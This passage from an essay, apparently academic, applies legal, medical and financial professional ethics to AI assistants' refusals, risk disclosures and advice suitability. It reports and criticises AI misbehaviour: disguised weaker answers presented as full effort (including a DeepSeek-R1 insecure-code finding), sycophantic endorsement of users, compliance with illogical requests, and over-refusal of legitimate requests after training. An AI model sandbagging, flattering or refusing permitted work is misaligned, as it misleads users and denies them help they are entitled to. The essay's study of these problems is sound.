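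Each state decides whether to adopt the change. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* (2025) includes the duty. Minnesota had not adopted it when Wernz reviewed the subject in *Quandaries & Quagmires* (2025). A D.C. Bar committee (2026) proposed changing only the comments to D.C.'s rule.

Personalization could easily train the same duty to ask questions out of an assistant. Users dislike questions about their motives, and a user who gives every such question a thumbs-down teaches the system to stop asking. A lawyer who avoided questions to keep a client happy would come close to willful blindness. Memory makes the problem worse, because an assistant that remembers a request for an ex-partner's work schedule has more reason to hesitate when the same user later asks how to open a particular lock. But an assistant that questioned everyone who asked about locks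 would be very irritating, and the ABA's risk-based approach also allows for this.

Two further rules concern what lawyers tell a court. Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims but permits a good-faith argument for changing the law, and it allows a criminal defendant to make the prosecution prove every element of the charge. So an assistant can draft a weak argument, but it should not invent a statute to support it. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from offering evidence she knows to be false. If she only reasonably believes it is false, she may refuse to offer it, unless it is the testimony of a criminal defendant, who can insist on testifying unless she knows the testimony is false.

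The US Supreme Court considered such a lie in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986). Emanuel Whiteside, on trial in Iowa for stabbing a man to death, had told his lawyer that he thought the man had a gun but that he had not seen one. Shortly before the trial, Whiteside said he would testify to seeing "something metallic", since otherwise he was "dead". His lawyer told him that this would be perjury and that he would tell the judge if Whiteside did it. The lawyer also explained that self-defense required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger, even if there was no gun. Whiteside testified to that belief and admitted that he had seen no gun. The jury convicted him, and all nine justices agreed that his lawyer had not denied him effective assistance.

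Whiteside's lawyer told his client that he would not present one false sentence of testimony, and went on defending him with a truthful argument. An assistant can do much the same when a user with six years' experience wants to claim ten on a job application. It can decline to write "ten" and present the six years as strongly as it honestly can.

### Danger to other people and the limits of confidentiality

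Sometimes declining to help isn't enough to protect the person at risk. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this might mean warning the victim or calling the police. Justice Clark objected in dissent that patients who expect exposure will not confide in therapists, so fewer dangerous people will get treatment.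 American states still differ on whether therapists are required or only permitted to warn.

Lawyers have faced the same dispute. The Kansas Courts' *Client-Lawyer Relationship* defends secrecy on the grounds that clients who can speak freely give their lawyers a chance to talk them out of doing harm. But the ABA's Rule 1.6(b) permits a lawyer to reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, and the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires it. An earlier version of the ABA rule required the danger to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers' competing obligations* shows the flaw in that requirement with the example of a company that dumps plutonium. Its lawyer has to stay silent because the groundwater will take years to kill anyone. The ABA's *Rule 1.6* also permits disclosure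 to prevent or repair serious financial injury from a client's crime or fraud if the client used the lawyer's services to commit it.

Developers have begun to set their own thresholds for reporting users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a conversation to the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, which restores the condition that the ABA dropped. A therapist knows the patient, but an assistant may mistake a novelist's notes or a bad joke for a threat, and a mistaken report can send armed police to someone's door. Reporting a user should therefore require much stronger evidence than declining a request. A user's standing instruction to keep everything secret should not affect either decision, because the person in danger never agreed to it.

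### Whether the asymmetry holds for information

The law lets patients refuse more than they can demand because a demand places a greater burden on other people. A refusal requires only that others leave the patient alone, and treating someone who has refused is an assault on the body. Meeting a demand requires someone else to contribute labor and judgment and to answer for the result. It may also take up an operating room that another patient needs.

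Most of this applies only weakly when the service is a conversation. Telling someone how a drug works doesn't touch anyone's body, displace another patient or cost much, and the user still has to decide what to do with the answer. Medicine already treats information differently from treatment. According to the AMA, a doctor may refuse on grounds of conscience to perform a procedure but must still tell the patient about it as an option.

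An assistant is usually wrong to cite medical practice as a reason for withholding facts about a user's own choices. Medicine's professional rules support refusing to operate, prescribe or recommend, but they give much less support to refusing to explain what an operation involves, even when the person asking seems likely to choose badly.

The asymmetry between refusing and demanding still holds in one respect, because nobody can demand a professional opinion that the professional does not hold. A patient can decline to hear a diagnosis but can't order a different one. The woman with $400,000 in savings asked the assistant to stop warning her, which resembles refusing treatment, and within limits the assistant can honor that. If she asked it to say "it's safe," she would be demanding an opinion it doesn't hold, and her right to decline an assessment doesn't cover that.

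Information can also give someone the means to harm others. Directions for laundering a bribe give launderers most of what they need, so the lawyers' distinction between explaining consequences and supplying the means applies fully. The case for refusal is stronger still when an assistant acts as well as talks. If it places the order or sends the letter, it supplies labor much as a doctor does, and the same objections apply to a user's demand for it.

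### What a refusal leaves the client entitled to

Professionals have duties to a client after refusing a request because the client still has the problem that prompted it. The GMC says that doctors with a conscientious objection must not leave patients "with nowhere to turn". The doctor must tell the patient that she does not provide the treatment, without implying any judgment of the patient. She must also explain the patient's right to see a colleague who does not share the objection, and make sure the patient has enough information to arrange it. If it isn't practical for the patient to arrange this, the doctor must see that arrangements are made without delay.

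For disputes about ineffective treatment, the AMA recommends a longer process. The physician discusses the patient's goals, promises that appropriate care and symptom relief will continue, and tries to negotiate a plan. If that fails, an ethics committee can review the case, and after that the physician should try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide the treatment. The request may go unmet only if no transfer is possible.

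The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *World Medical Association Affirms Conscience Rights* argues that referring a patient to someone who will do a grave wrong is taking part in that wrong. It compares such a referral to refusing to falsify a tax return but recommending someone who will. The argument works well for tax fraud but is weaker for a lawful treatment on which conscientious doctors disagree, because the patient is entitled to seek it. The AMA asks doctors who cannot in conscience refer a patient to offer impartial guidance instead on how the patient can find out about access.

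The alternative an assistant should offer depends on why it refused. When it lacks competence or the matter is open to reasonable disagreement, it can send the user to a pharmacist, a lawyer or a better source, although it has no referral network of its own. When fulfilling the request would wrong somebody, the assistant should look for a lawful way to reach the user's underlying goal. For example, someone who wants a forged reference because a former employer has closed down could prove they held the job with tax records or a letter from a former colleague.

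Lawyers also have duties about when and how they stop representing a client. A lawyer doesn't have to withdraw just because a client suggests something illegal. She first explains the limits on what she can do, and under the ABA's rule she must withdraw if the client persists in seeking help with a crime or fraud. When she withdraws, she must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding unearned fees. A court can order her to continue even when she has good cause to withdraw.

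Similar rules apply when an assistant is halfway through a task. Suppose it is preparing a user's tax return and the user tells it to leave out $9,000 of income. It should object before filing anything. If the user persists, it should stop, return the documents and the finished parts, list what remains and mention the deadline. If it quit the evening before the deadline without telling the user, the user could face a late-filing penalty unrelated to the missing income.

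### How professional refusals hold under pressure

In a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2005, Richard Kravitz and colleagues tested how a patient's request for a drug affects what doctors prescribe. They sent 18 actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary-care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Each actor described either major depression or adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress for which the case for an antidepressant is weak. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the actor asked for the brand Paxil after seeing an advertisement, asked more generally about medication, or made no request. The table shows the share of visits that ended with an antidepressant prescription.

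| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

For the milder condition, naming a brand made a prescription more than five times as likely. Because the researchers assigned the requests at random, the requests must have caused most of that difference. But giving way was not always a mistake, because requests also corrected the doctors' tendency to do too little for major depression. Among the actors portraying that condition, 56% of those who asked for nothing received minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a mental health referral or an early follow-up), compared with 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who asked about medication in general.

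The actors were all middle-aged white women on a first visit, and doctors suspected an actor in 13% of visits. No real patient took the pills, so the trial can't show harm. It also tested a discretionary decision, since an antidepressant for adjustment disorder is doubtful but not forbidden. Doctors might have resisted a request for something plainly dangerous more firmly. The trial also didn't test pressure that builds up over time, as it can on a personalized assistant. These doctors heard one request from a stranger, whereas a user term carries a complaint into a conversation months later.

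Paterniti and colleagues (2010) later examined how the doctors in the trial refused requests. In 53 of the 84 refusals they could analyze, the doctor explored why the patient wanted the drug, referred the patient to a mental health professional or offered a different diagnosis. In 26, the doctor offered a sleeping aid or tests instead, and in five the doctor simply rejected the request. The actors reported higher satisfaction after refusals that took the patient's perspective into account. Their ratings are weak evidence about real patients, but they suggest that developers can build assistants that refuse some requests and still keep users reasonably content.

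The evidence about lawyers comes from a 2014 undercover investigation by Global Witness, an anti-corruption group. Its investigator posed as an adviser to a government minister from a poor West African country. The minister supposedly wanted to bring suspicious money into the United States and buy a house, a jet and a yacht without his name appearing. The investigator contacted 50 firms and secretly filmed meetings with 16 lawyers at 13 New York firms. Global Witness reported in 2016 that lawyers at 12 of the 13 had suggested ways to move the money, generally through anonymous companies or trusts. Only one lawyer turned the investigator down on the spot.

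These figures are weak evidence about lawyers in general. The 13 firms were those willing to meet, there was no comparison group, and nobody tested what the same lawyers told an ordinary client. The talks were also preliminary. None of the firms took the minister on as a client, and some of the lawyers might have refused after making their checks. Even so, Washington Lawyer (2020), the D.C. Bar's magazine, described most of the lawyers as having engaged, at best, in "unflattering preliminary discussions".

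For an assistant, though, a preliminary discussion may be the entire service. A law firm can sketch a corporate structure, run its checks and then decline the client before forming any companies. An assistant that sketches the same structure and then says it can't help with money laundering has already helped. When the information itself would give the user the means to do harm, the assistant has to ask any questions before it answers.

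### Giving a weaker answer without saying so

An assistant can avoid the awkwardness of refusing by giving a worse answer and presenting it as its best. It might leave a crucial step out of a set of instructions, write a deliberately flat speech for a cause it has learned to avoid, or claim not to know. The user then thinks she got what she asked for.

In hospitals, a disguised refusal is called a slow code: when a family insists on resuscitation that the staff think is useless, the team only pretends to make a full effort. Most medical ethicists condemn the practice as deception. The pediatricians John Lantos and William Meadow defended a limited form of it in 2011, arguing that a symbolic attempt can spare grieving parents from having to choose their child's death. Even if they are right, their argument depends on no useful treatment being left. A user who asks an assistant about a tax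 problem or a lump in her neck can still get help elsewhere, but she has no reason to look for it if the assistant disguises its refusal.

Hidden refusals can also affect particular groups without anyone planning it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of baseline tests, and in about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not establish that anyone had designed the effect, and suggested it might be a side effect of political training. A user in Tibet would have seen only code that seemed to work, but could have tried another model if DeepSeek-R1 had openly refused.

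Training on individual ratings favors hidden refusals, where the assistant leaves something out without saying so, over open ones. A user annoyed by an open refusal can press thumbs-down, which lowers the user term $d_u$ for answers of that kind, but she can't penalize an omission she never notices. A developer who penalizes visible refusals without also checking the quality of the answers that replace them will tend to get fewer refusals and more bad answers.

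OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model should be explicit when it cannot fulfill an instruction and then attempt the rest. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that the model should act as a transparent conscientious objector, which need not always give its reasons but should not pretend to be doing its best. Allowing the model to withhold its reasons is sensible because a full explanation can show a malicious user how to rephrase the request. Similarly, a lawyer who withdraws to avoid helping with misconduct may have to keep the facts confidential and tell the judge only that professional considerations require the withdrawal.

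### Refusals that preference should not move

These rules support a second candidate principle. An assistant should refuse some requests no matter how much the user wants them granted. When it refuses, it should say so openly, refuse only the part that is ruled out, and offer the best alternative it can.

The strongest candidates for the list are requests for help harming other people, for help with crime or fraud, and for assurances the assistant has good reason to think false. Refusals on these grounds can still depend on facts. It can be right to give a pharmacist and a 14-year-old different answers about a lethal dose, but neither should get a different answer by complaining more often. The table shows how narrow such a refusal can be.

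| Request | What the assistant declines | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me that putting $240,000 into this stock is safe" | The assurance | Explain how to place the order, and offer to work out what she would have left after a fall |
| "Backdate this invoice so I get the tax deduction" | The false date | Explain which year the expense belongs to and how to correct a return |
| "Say double the dose is fine" | The endorsement | Explain what the drug does at higher doses and suggest asking a pharmacist about the pain |
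| "Help me read my husband's messages" | Access to his phone | Help her plan a conversation with him, or find a lawyer if she is thinking of divorce |

Requests that put only the user at risk are the hardest to judge. Under JJ's case, professionals may decline to take part in a danger that a capable adult has accepted, but the staff in that case would have had to put the food in his mouth. Explaining how to fast for five days or climb alone in winter isn't comparable. If an assistant refuses to do so, the reason is usually paternalism or fear of liability, and the developer should say which.

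If users can't train an assistant out of a refusal, they also can't correct a refusal that is mistaken. A client whose lawyer wrongly decides that a claim is frivolous can ask another lawyer, but an assistant's mistaken rule turns away every user with the same legitimate request. Developers therefore need to give users a way to contest refusals that is separate from their personal ratings. Complaints about a rule should go to someone who can change it for everyone. If a thumbs-down changed the rule for one user, that would reward persistence whether or not the complaint had merit.

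## Telling users what they would rather not hear

An assistant that agrees to help still has to decide what else to tell the user. If the woman with $400,000 asks which type of order to use, the assistant can answer her question fully without mentioning what happens to her savings if the stock falls. For most of the twentieth century, doctors faced a similar choice about whether to mention the risks of treatment, and courts mostly let them follow the customs of their profession.

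### From medical custom to the patient's needs

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis but did not tell him. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence later testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might scare patients away from surgery they needed.

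In the early 1970s, most American courts asked whether doctors customarily disclosed the risk. A federal appeals court rejected that test in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). The judges doubted that any such custom existed. A doctor who testified to one might only be giving a personal opinion, and a habit of never mentioning a risk could be mistaken for a deliberate policy. They also objected that the test let doctors control how much their patients could decide. Under the court's new test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. But doctors need not disclose every remote danger, nor dangers that most people know about, such as infection, or that the patient has already discovered.

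The court considered going further and requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would have thought important. It accepted that this would be best for the patient, but thought it unfair to doctors, who could hardly know what mattered to each patient. That objection is much weaker for an assistant with two years of someone's conversations on record.

About half of American states still judge whether a doctor told a patient enough by what other doctors customarily disclose. A developer uses a similar standard when it bases what its assistant should disclose on what competing assistants disclose. If those assistants were trained on the same kind of user ratings, they may all have learned to leave out the same things without anyone deciding they should.

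### Knowing the patient adds to the duty

Australia's High Court went further in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), holding that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. Maree Whitaker, who was almost blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about the risks before she agreed to surgery on it. The surgeon did not mention a chance of roughly 1 in 14,000 that she would lose the sight in her good eye, and she lost it.

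Lords Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, adopted the same rule for the United Kingdom. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was just over five feet tall and was expecting a large baby. Mothers with diabetes have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders get stuck. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. Even when the shoulders stick, permanent harm to the baby is rare, and McLellan believed if she raised the problem "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in women's interests. She also decided against a final scan because Montgomery was becoming anxious about the baby's size. During the birth the shoulders stuck, the baby was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he developed cerebral palsy.

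The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery. They accepted evidence that responsible doctors would also have kept quiet, and held that her repeated worries about the baby's size were not questions about a specific risk. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, holding that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would probably think it significant. Montgomery's worries count as evidence of what mattered to her. A percentage cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the same risk can matter much more to one patient than to another.

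*Montgomery* itself requires professionals to personalize what they say, and knowing more about a client adds to what they must disclose. For example, thyroid surgery can damage the nerves that control the voice, so a surgeon who knows that a patient sings for a living should discuss even a small risk of hoarseness. Similarly, if an assistant's memory shows that a user drives a truck at night, its answer about hay fever tablets should mention drowsiness, even if she prefers short answers.

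Facts about someone's circumstances can also make a risk irrelevant, as when a drug is dangerous only in pregnancy and the patient is a man. But the patient's likely reaction to a risk is no reason to hide it. McLellan was sure that women would choose differently if they knew of the risk, and the judges treated this as further evidence that she should have told Montgomery. A system that relies on a per-user score can make the same mistake. If a user reacts badly to warnings about one subject, the system learns to avoid it, although the user's reaction may mean that this subject matters most to their decision.

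The judges in both cases allowed a doctor to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. Assistants should rarely rely on that exception, since they cannot examine anyone and often have only a few messages to go on.

Kerr and Reed conceded that their test would make lawsuits less predictable, but thought that protecting patients justified this. Developers will have a similar problem, because checking that an assistant gives a fixed list of warnings is easier than checking that it has correctly judged what matters to one user.

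### Which alternatives to mention

The duty to discuss alternatives has limits. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the family of a man who died after a cardiac arrest. He had come to hospital twice with chest pains, and a cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs because she judged them inappropriate for him. His family argued that she should have discussed the drugs with him. The court held that doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives, but may rule out an option as unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment. In the court's example, a doctor who properly narrows ten possible treatments to four need not discuss the other six. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that she cannot then mention only her favorite of the four.

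On this approach, an assistant should mention one or two obvious alternatives, such as buying less of the stock or choosing a fund that holds many companies, even though the woman is enthusiastic about the stock. It need not go through every investment on the market. But *McCulloch* requires a profession whose opinion a court can consult, and assistants do not have one. The nearest substitute is the standard of the field the question belongs to, which here is what competent financial planners would consider reasonable.

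### Candid advice from lawyers

*Rule 1.4 Communication* in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct, which closely follows the ABA's model, requires a lawyer to explain a matter as far as reasonably necessary for the client to make informed decisions. *Rule 2.1 Advisor* in the same rules separately requires independent judgment and candid advice. According to its official commentary, clients may not want to face unpleasant facts. A lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale and put advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", but should not withhold it because the client will dislike it.

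The commentary on Rule 1.4 allows a lawyer to delay passing on information if the client would be likely to react imprudently. For example, a lawyer might withhold a psychiatric diagnosis when the psychiatrist says that disclosing it would harm the client. But lawyers may never withhold information to serve their own interest or convenience. A company that softened bad news to keep its subscribers would be withholding information in its own interest.

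Lawyers ordinarily wait for a client to ask before giving advice. But a lawyer may have to speak up unasked when a client proposes something that relates to the lawyer's work and is likely to have substantial adverse legal consequences. By analogy, if the woman asks only about order types, the assistant should still mention a serious risk in the purchase itself, though it has much less reason to comment on her diet.

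### What assistants do now

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would correct a simple medical mistake. They chose 50 drugs that each have a brand name and a generic name, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. They asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that one version had new side effects and that they should take the other instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the request makes no sense, and earlier work had shown that these models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied all 50 times. Llama3-8B complied 47 times. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21 times.

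Small changes to the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall how the names matched, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused with a correct explanation 47 times out of 50. Training GPT-4o mini on 300 examples raised its refusals on a separate set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. But it then complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, and the trained Llama3-8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance, but an assistant that turned away a quarter of sensible requests would be frustrating to use. Twenty requests are also too few for a reliable estimate.

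The study tested obedience to a mistaken instruction more than deference to a user's wishes, since no user in the prompts wanted to believe that the drugs differed. But it does show that a model can have the relevant fact and still not use it to correct someone.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are less sycophantic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the default version scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements from ChatGPT, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results concern sycophancy in general, so we cannot infer from them how GPT-5 would handle the drug letters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work on user profiles suggests that personalization can undo some of the improvement.

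*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 48% more often than the human advisers did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

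They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers set the model to either endorse or disapprove of what the participant had done. Participants who got the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. A user term fitted to such ratings would favor answers that take the user's side.

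Another experiment, in which 804 people read about imagined conflicts, varied both the content and the tone of the reply. The content affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-sounding tone had about the same effect on both as a neutral, machine-like one. This suggests that an assistant can be as warm as a user likes without distorting her judgment much, provided the content is sound, and that a cooler tone would not make flattery safe.

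The experiments measured what people said they would do soon afterwards, and the conflicts in the live chats were fairly minor. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, so the disapproving model may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. An assistant that says nothing about a risk in a user's plan may therefore seem to endorse the plan.

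OpenAI's Model Spec has warned against sycophancy since February 2025. The version from that month, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says that an assistant "may politely push back" on a request that goes against the user's best interests. The 2025 rule on sycophancy adds that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model may empathize with a user's view but should not change its position just to agree. The October 2025 version also has a general provision that helps with false premises. It says that an instruction does not apply if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken, which would cover the letters in the drug study.

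OpenAI also promises users of its consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Doctors owe their patients more than access. Montgomery had access in the sense that McLellan said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically.

### Declining to be told

A patient can choose not to know the risks of her treatment. Kerr and Reed compare her to someone who ignores the leaflet in a box of medicine, and say that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear she would rather not. The GMC's consent guidance at the time told doctors to respect such a wish as far as possible, but still try to give basic information, including whether a procedure carried any serious risks.

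Turning down a test is different from turning down information about it. Rena Truman declined the cervical smears her doctor recommended over several years, but she hadn't refused to hear why they mattered, and he never explained what she risked by going without them. She died of cervical cancer at 30. In *Truman v Thomas* (1980), Chief Justice Bird wrote for a 4–3 majority of the California Supreme Court that a jury could find the doctor negligent.

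Clients can decline a lawyer's advice more easily than they can decline information about their own case. Under the commentary on Rule 2.1, a lawyer ordinarily has no duty to give advice the client has said she doesn't want, but may offer it if doing so seems to be in her interest. If a client asks for purely technical advice, the lawyer may give an experienced client only that, but may need to tell an inexperienced one that the matter involves more than technical questions. A client can also say in advance which settlement offers she would accept, so that the lawyer need not consult her about each one. But Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) says that a lawyer must pass on material information even if the client doesn't want to hear it.

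The standing instruction "no more warnings" is much broader than any of these waivers. A patient who declines to hear about risks has a particular operation in mind, but the instruction could also cover drug interactions and scams that the user was not thinking about when she wrote it. Like a client's advance permission to a lawyer, it should apply only to the plan the user had in mind, and only to the risks of that plan she has already heard about. A pattern of thumbs-down ratings should not count as a waiver, because a patient can decline to hear about risks only if she makes that wish clear.

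If there is a serious risk that the woman has not heard about, she can't knowingly decline to hear about it without learning something of what it is. A doctor can describe such a risk in general terms and ask whether the patient wants the details. Likewise, the assistant could tell the woman that there is a risk they have not discussed, that it could affect the $150,000 she needs, and that it can explain if she wants. This reveals part of the answer, which is a loss to someone who hoped not to think about it. That loss seems justified when she is about to commit $240,000. It would not be justified for a dying patient who has made all her treatment decisions and doesn't want to know her odds, because the duty to disclose exists mainly to help people choose.

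### How, how often and whether

The candidate principle is that an assistant may adapt how it answers to the user, but should not leave out facts or material risks. A user can still decline to hear about a risk if she says so explicitly, and the system should not infer this from her ratings. In practice, the assistant has to decide separately how to state a risk, how often to repeat it, and whether to mention it at all.

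| Choice | What the user can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| How to state a risk | Tone, length, technical detail and place in the answer | She should still come away understanding the risk |
| How often to state it | She can stop reminders about a risk she has understood | A new risk or a material change in her circumstances reopens the subject |
| Whether to state it at all | She can decline the details once she knows what kind of risk it is | The assistant should not offer reassurance instead, and she cannot waive warnings about harm to others |

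Suppose the woman writes that she is buying $240,000 of the stock on Monday and asks what kind of order to use. The assistant has her instruction to stop warning her and knows that she likes short answers. If it has never shown her what a fall would cost, this would be an acceptable reply:

> I'd use a limit order, which sets the most you'll pay per share. We haven't covered what happens if the stock halves. If the rest of your money holds its value, you'll have $280,000, or $130,000 after the $150,000 you need in three years. If you're comfortable with that, I won't keep bringing it up.

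If she saw those figures last week and replied that she accepted the risk, a different answer would be acceptable:

> Leaving the risks aside, as you asked, I'd suggest a limit order, which sets the most you'll pay per share. If the price stays above your limit, the order won't go through.

The opening phrase reminds her that the assistant is staying quiet at her request, so she is less likely to take its silence as approval. If the company announced the next day that regulators were investigating its accounts, the assistant should tell her, because she hadn't accepted that risk.

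This answer fails in either situation:

> I'd use a limit order, which sets the most you'll pay per share. You've clearly done your research, and a company this strong should be fine over three years.

It is short and friendly, and she would probably give it the highest rating of the three. But nobody can promise that one company's shares will be fine over three years, and she didn't ask for that promise when she told the assistant to stop the warnings. The second answer would also fail if she had never seen the figures, so an auditor can't judge that answer from its text alone and needs a record of what the assistant has already told the user.

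### Warnings that people ignore

One might object that warnings are useless because people stop reading them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. If trained doctors click past these warnings, ordinary users will surely skip a paragraph of caveats. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure in general has failed because people face far more of it than they can read or use.

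This is a strong argument against boilerplate, but the disclosure cases do not require it. *Canterbury v Spence* excuses doctors from discussing dangers the patient already knows about, and Kerr and Reed say that a doctor does not fulfill the duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical detail. An assistant is more prone than a doctor to say too much, because a doctor with ten minutes has to choose what to mention, while an assistant can add a dozen caveats at almost no cost to the company that runs it. A good test for each caveat is whether it could plausibly change what this user does, as the $130,000 figure might and "Stocks can go down" almost certainly won't.

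Deciding that the woman can't cope with a number is more condescending than showing it to her once. Kerr and Reed present disclosure as a way of treating patients as adults who can accept responsibility for the risks they take. Warnings can still be condescending, though. She is 58 and may have managed her own money for decades, and she has good reason to be annoyed if the assistant repeats the warning after she has replied.

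One warning may not always be enough. Roy Kessels's 2003 review of research on patients' memory reported that they immediately forget 40–80% of what medical staff tell them, so a user who says she understands a warning in March may not remember it in November. The value of a reminder depends partly on whether she can undo the decision. She can sell a stock the day after she buys it, so one clear warning is probably enough. If she were about to make an irreversible exchange of a guaranteed pension for a lump sum, a one-line reminder before she signed would be worth the irritation.

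## Checking that advice fits the person's circumstances

An assistant can disclose every material risk and still give bad advice. It might tell the woman exactly how far the stock could fall, but a recommendation to buy may still be wrong for someone who will soon be living on the money. A financial firm can't learn about a client's circumstances by examining her, so it has to ask. Regulators have set out in some detail what it must find out before it makes a recommendation.

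### What an American broker has to know

Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's circumstances as well as her stated wishes. Its best-known American version is Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule does not apply to chatbot developers, but it is a useful model because it divides the task of checking fit into steps.

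FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to first make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's investment profile. The profile covers age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, plus anything else the customer discloses. Most of these are facts about the customer's life, and only the objectives and risk tolerance are mainly about what she wants.

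The broker then has three obligations. Under reasonable-basis suitability, the broker must understand the product's risks and rewards and have good reason to think it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends something he doesn't understand breaks the rule even if it happens to suit the customer. Customer-specific suitability requires good reason to think the product suits this customer, given her profile. Quantitative suitability requires good reason to think a series of recommendations isn't excessive as a whole, even if each one is reasonable alone.

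The obligation to look at the whole series is important for an assistant. Suppose the woman asks about buying $48,000 of the stock in each of five conversations. An assistant that judges each purchase separately could approve all five without noticing that they total $240,000 in one company.

Two other provisions are relevant to chatbots. Brokers can't disclaim these duties, so adding "this is not financial advice" to a recommendation wouldn't excuse them. The rule also exempts general information that doesn't recommend a particular security, such as an explanation of diversification or the past returns of stocks and bonds, so a broker can provide it without knowing anything about the customer.

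### Best interest in America, suitability and appropriateness in Europe

If the woman went to a broker today, a stricter rule would apply, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. It took effect in June 2020 and governs brokers' recommendations to people investing for themselves or their families. Rule 2111 no longer covers those recommendations, but it still applies to customers such as companies and pension funds.

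Regulation Best Interest uses almost the same customer profile but requires more of brokers. They must reasonably believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, considering its cost, and they may not put their own interest ahead of the customer's. The SEC also expects them to consider reasonably available alternatives. An expensive fund might have passed as suitable under Rule 2111, but brokers would now struggle to justify recommending it if they also sold a nearly identical fund at half the price.

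The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its central requirements after leaving the EU. The law requires a firm that gives personal advice to assess suitability, based on the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. A firm that sells a complex product without advice need only assess appropriateness, based on the client's knowledge and experience. A retired options trader with no other savings could pass the appropriateness test for a product that might ruin him, because the test doesn't consider whether he can afford the loss.

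The tests also differ in what happens when the client won't answer. Under European rules, a firm that lacks the information it needs for a suitability assessment may not make a recommendation, whereas a firm assessing appropriateness can warn the client and go ahead. FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111 is slightly less strict for American brokers, who may recommend something despite gaps in the customer's profile if they still know enough to have a reasonable basis for it. But they may not fill the gaps with assumptions about what the customer declined to tell them.

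An assistant with a memory may infer from two years of conversations that a user is well off, because she writes about restaurants and foreign holidays. That inference is good enough for suggesting a restaurant but not for advising her about her life savings, since people with large debts also eat out and travel.

### Wanting risk and being able to afford it

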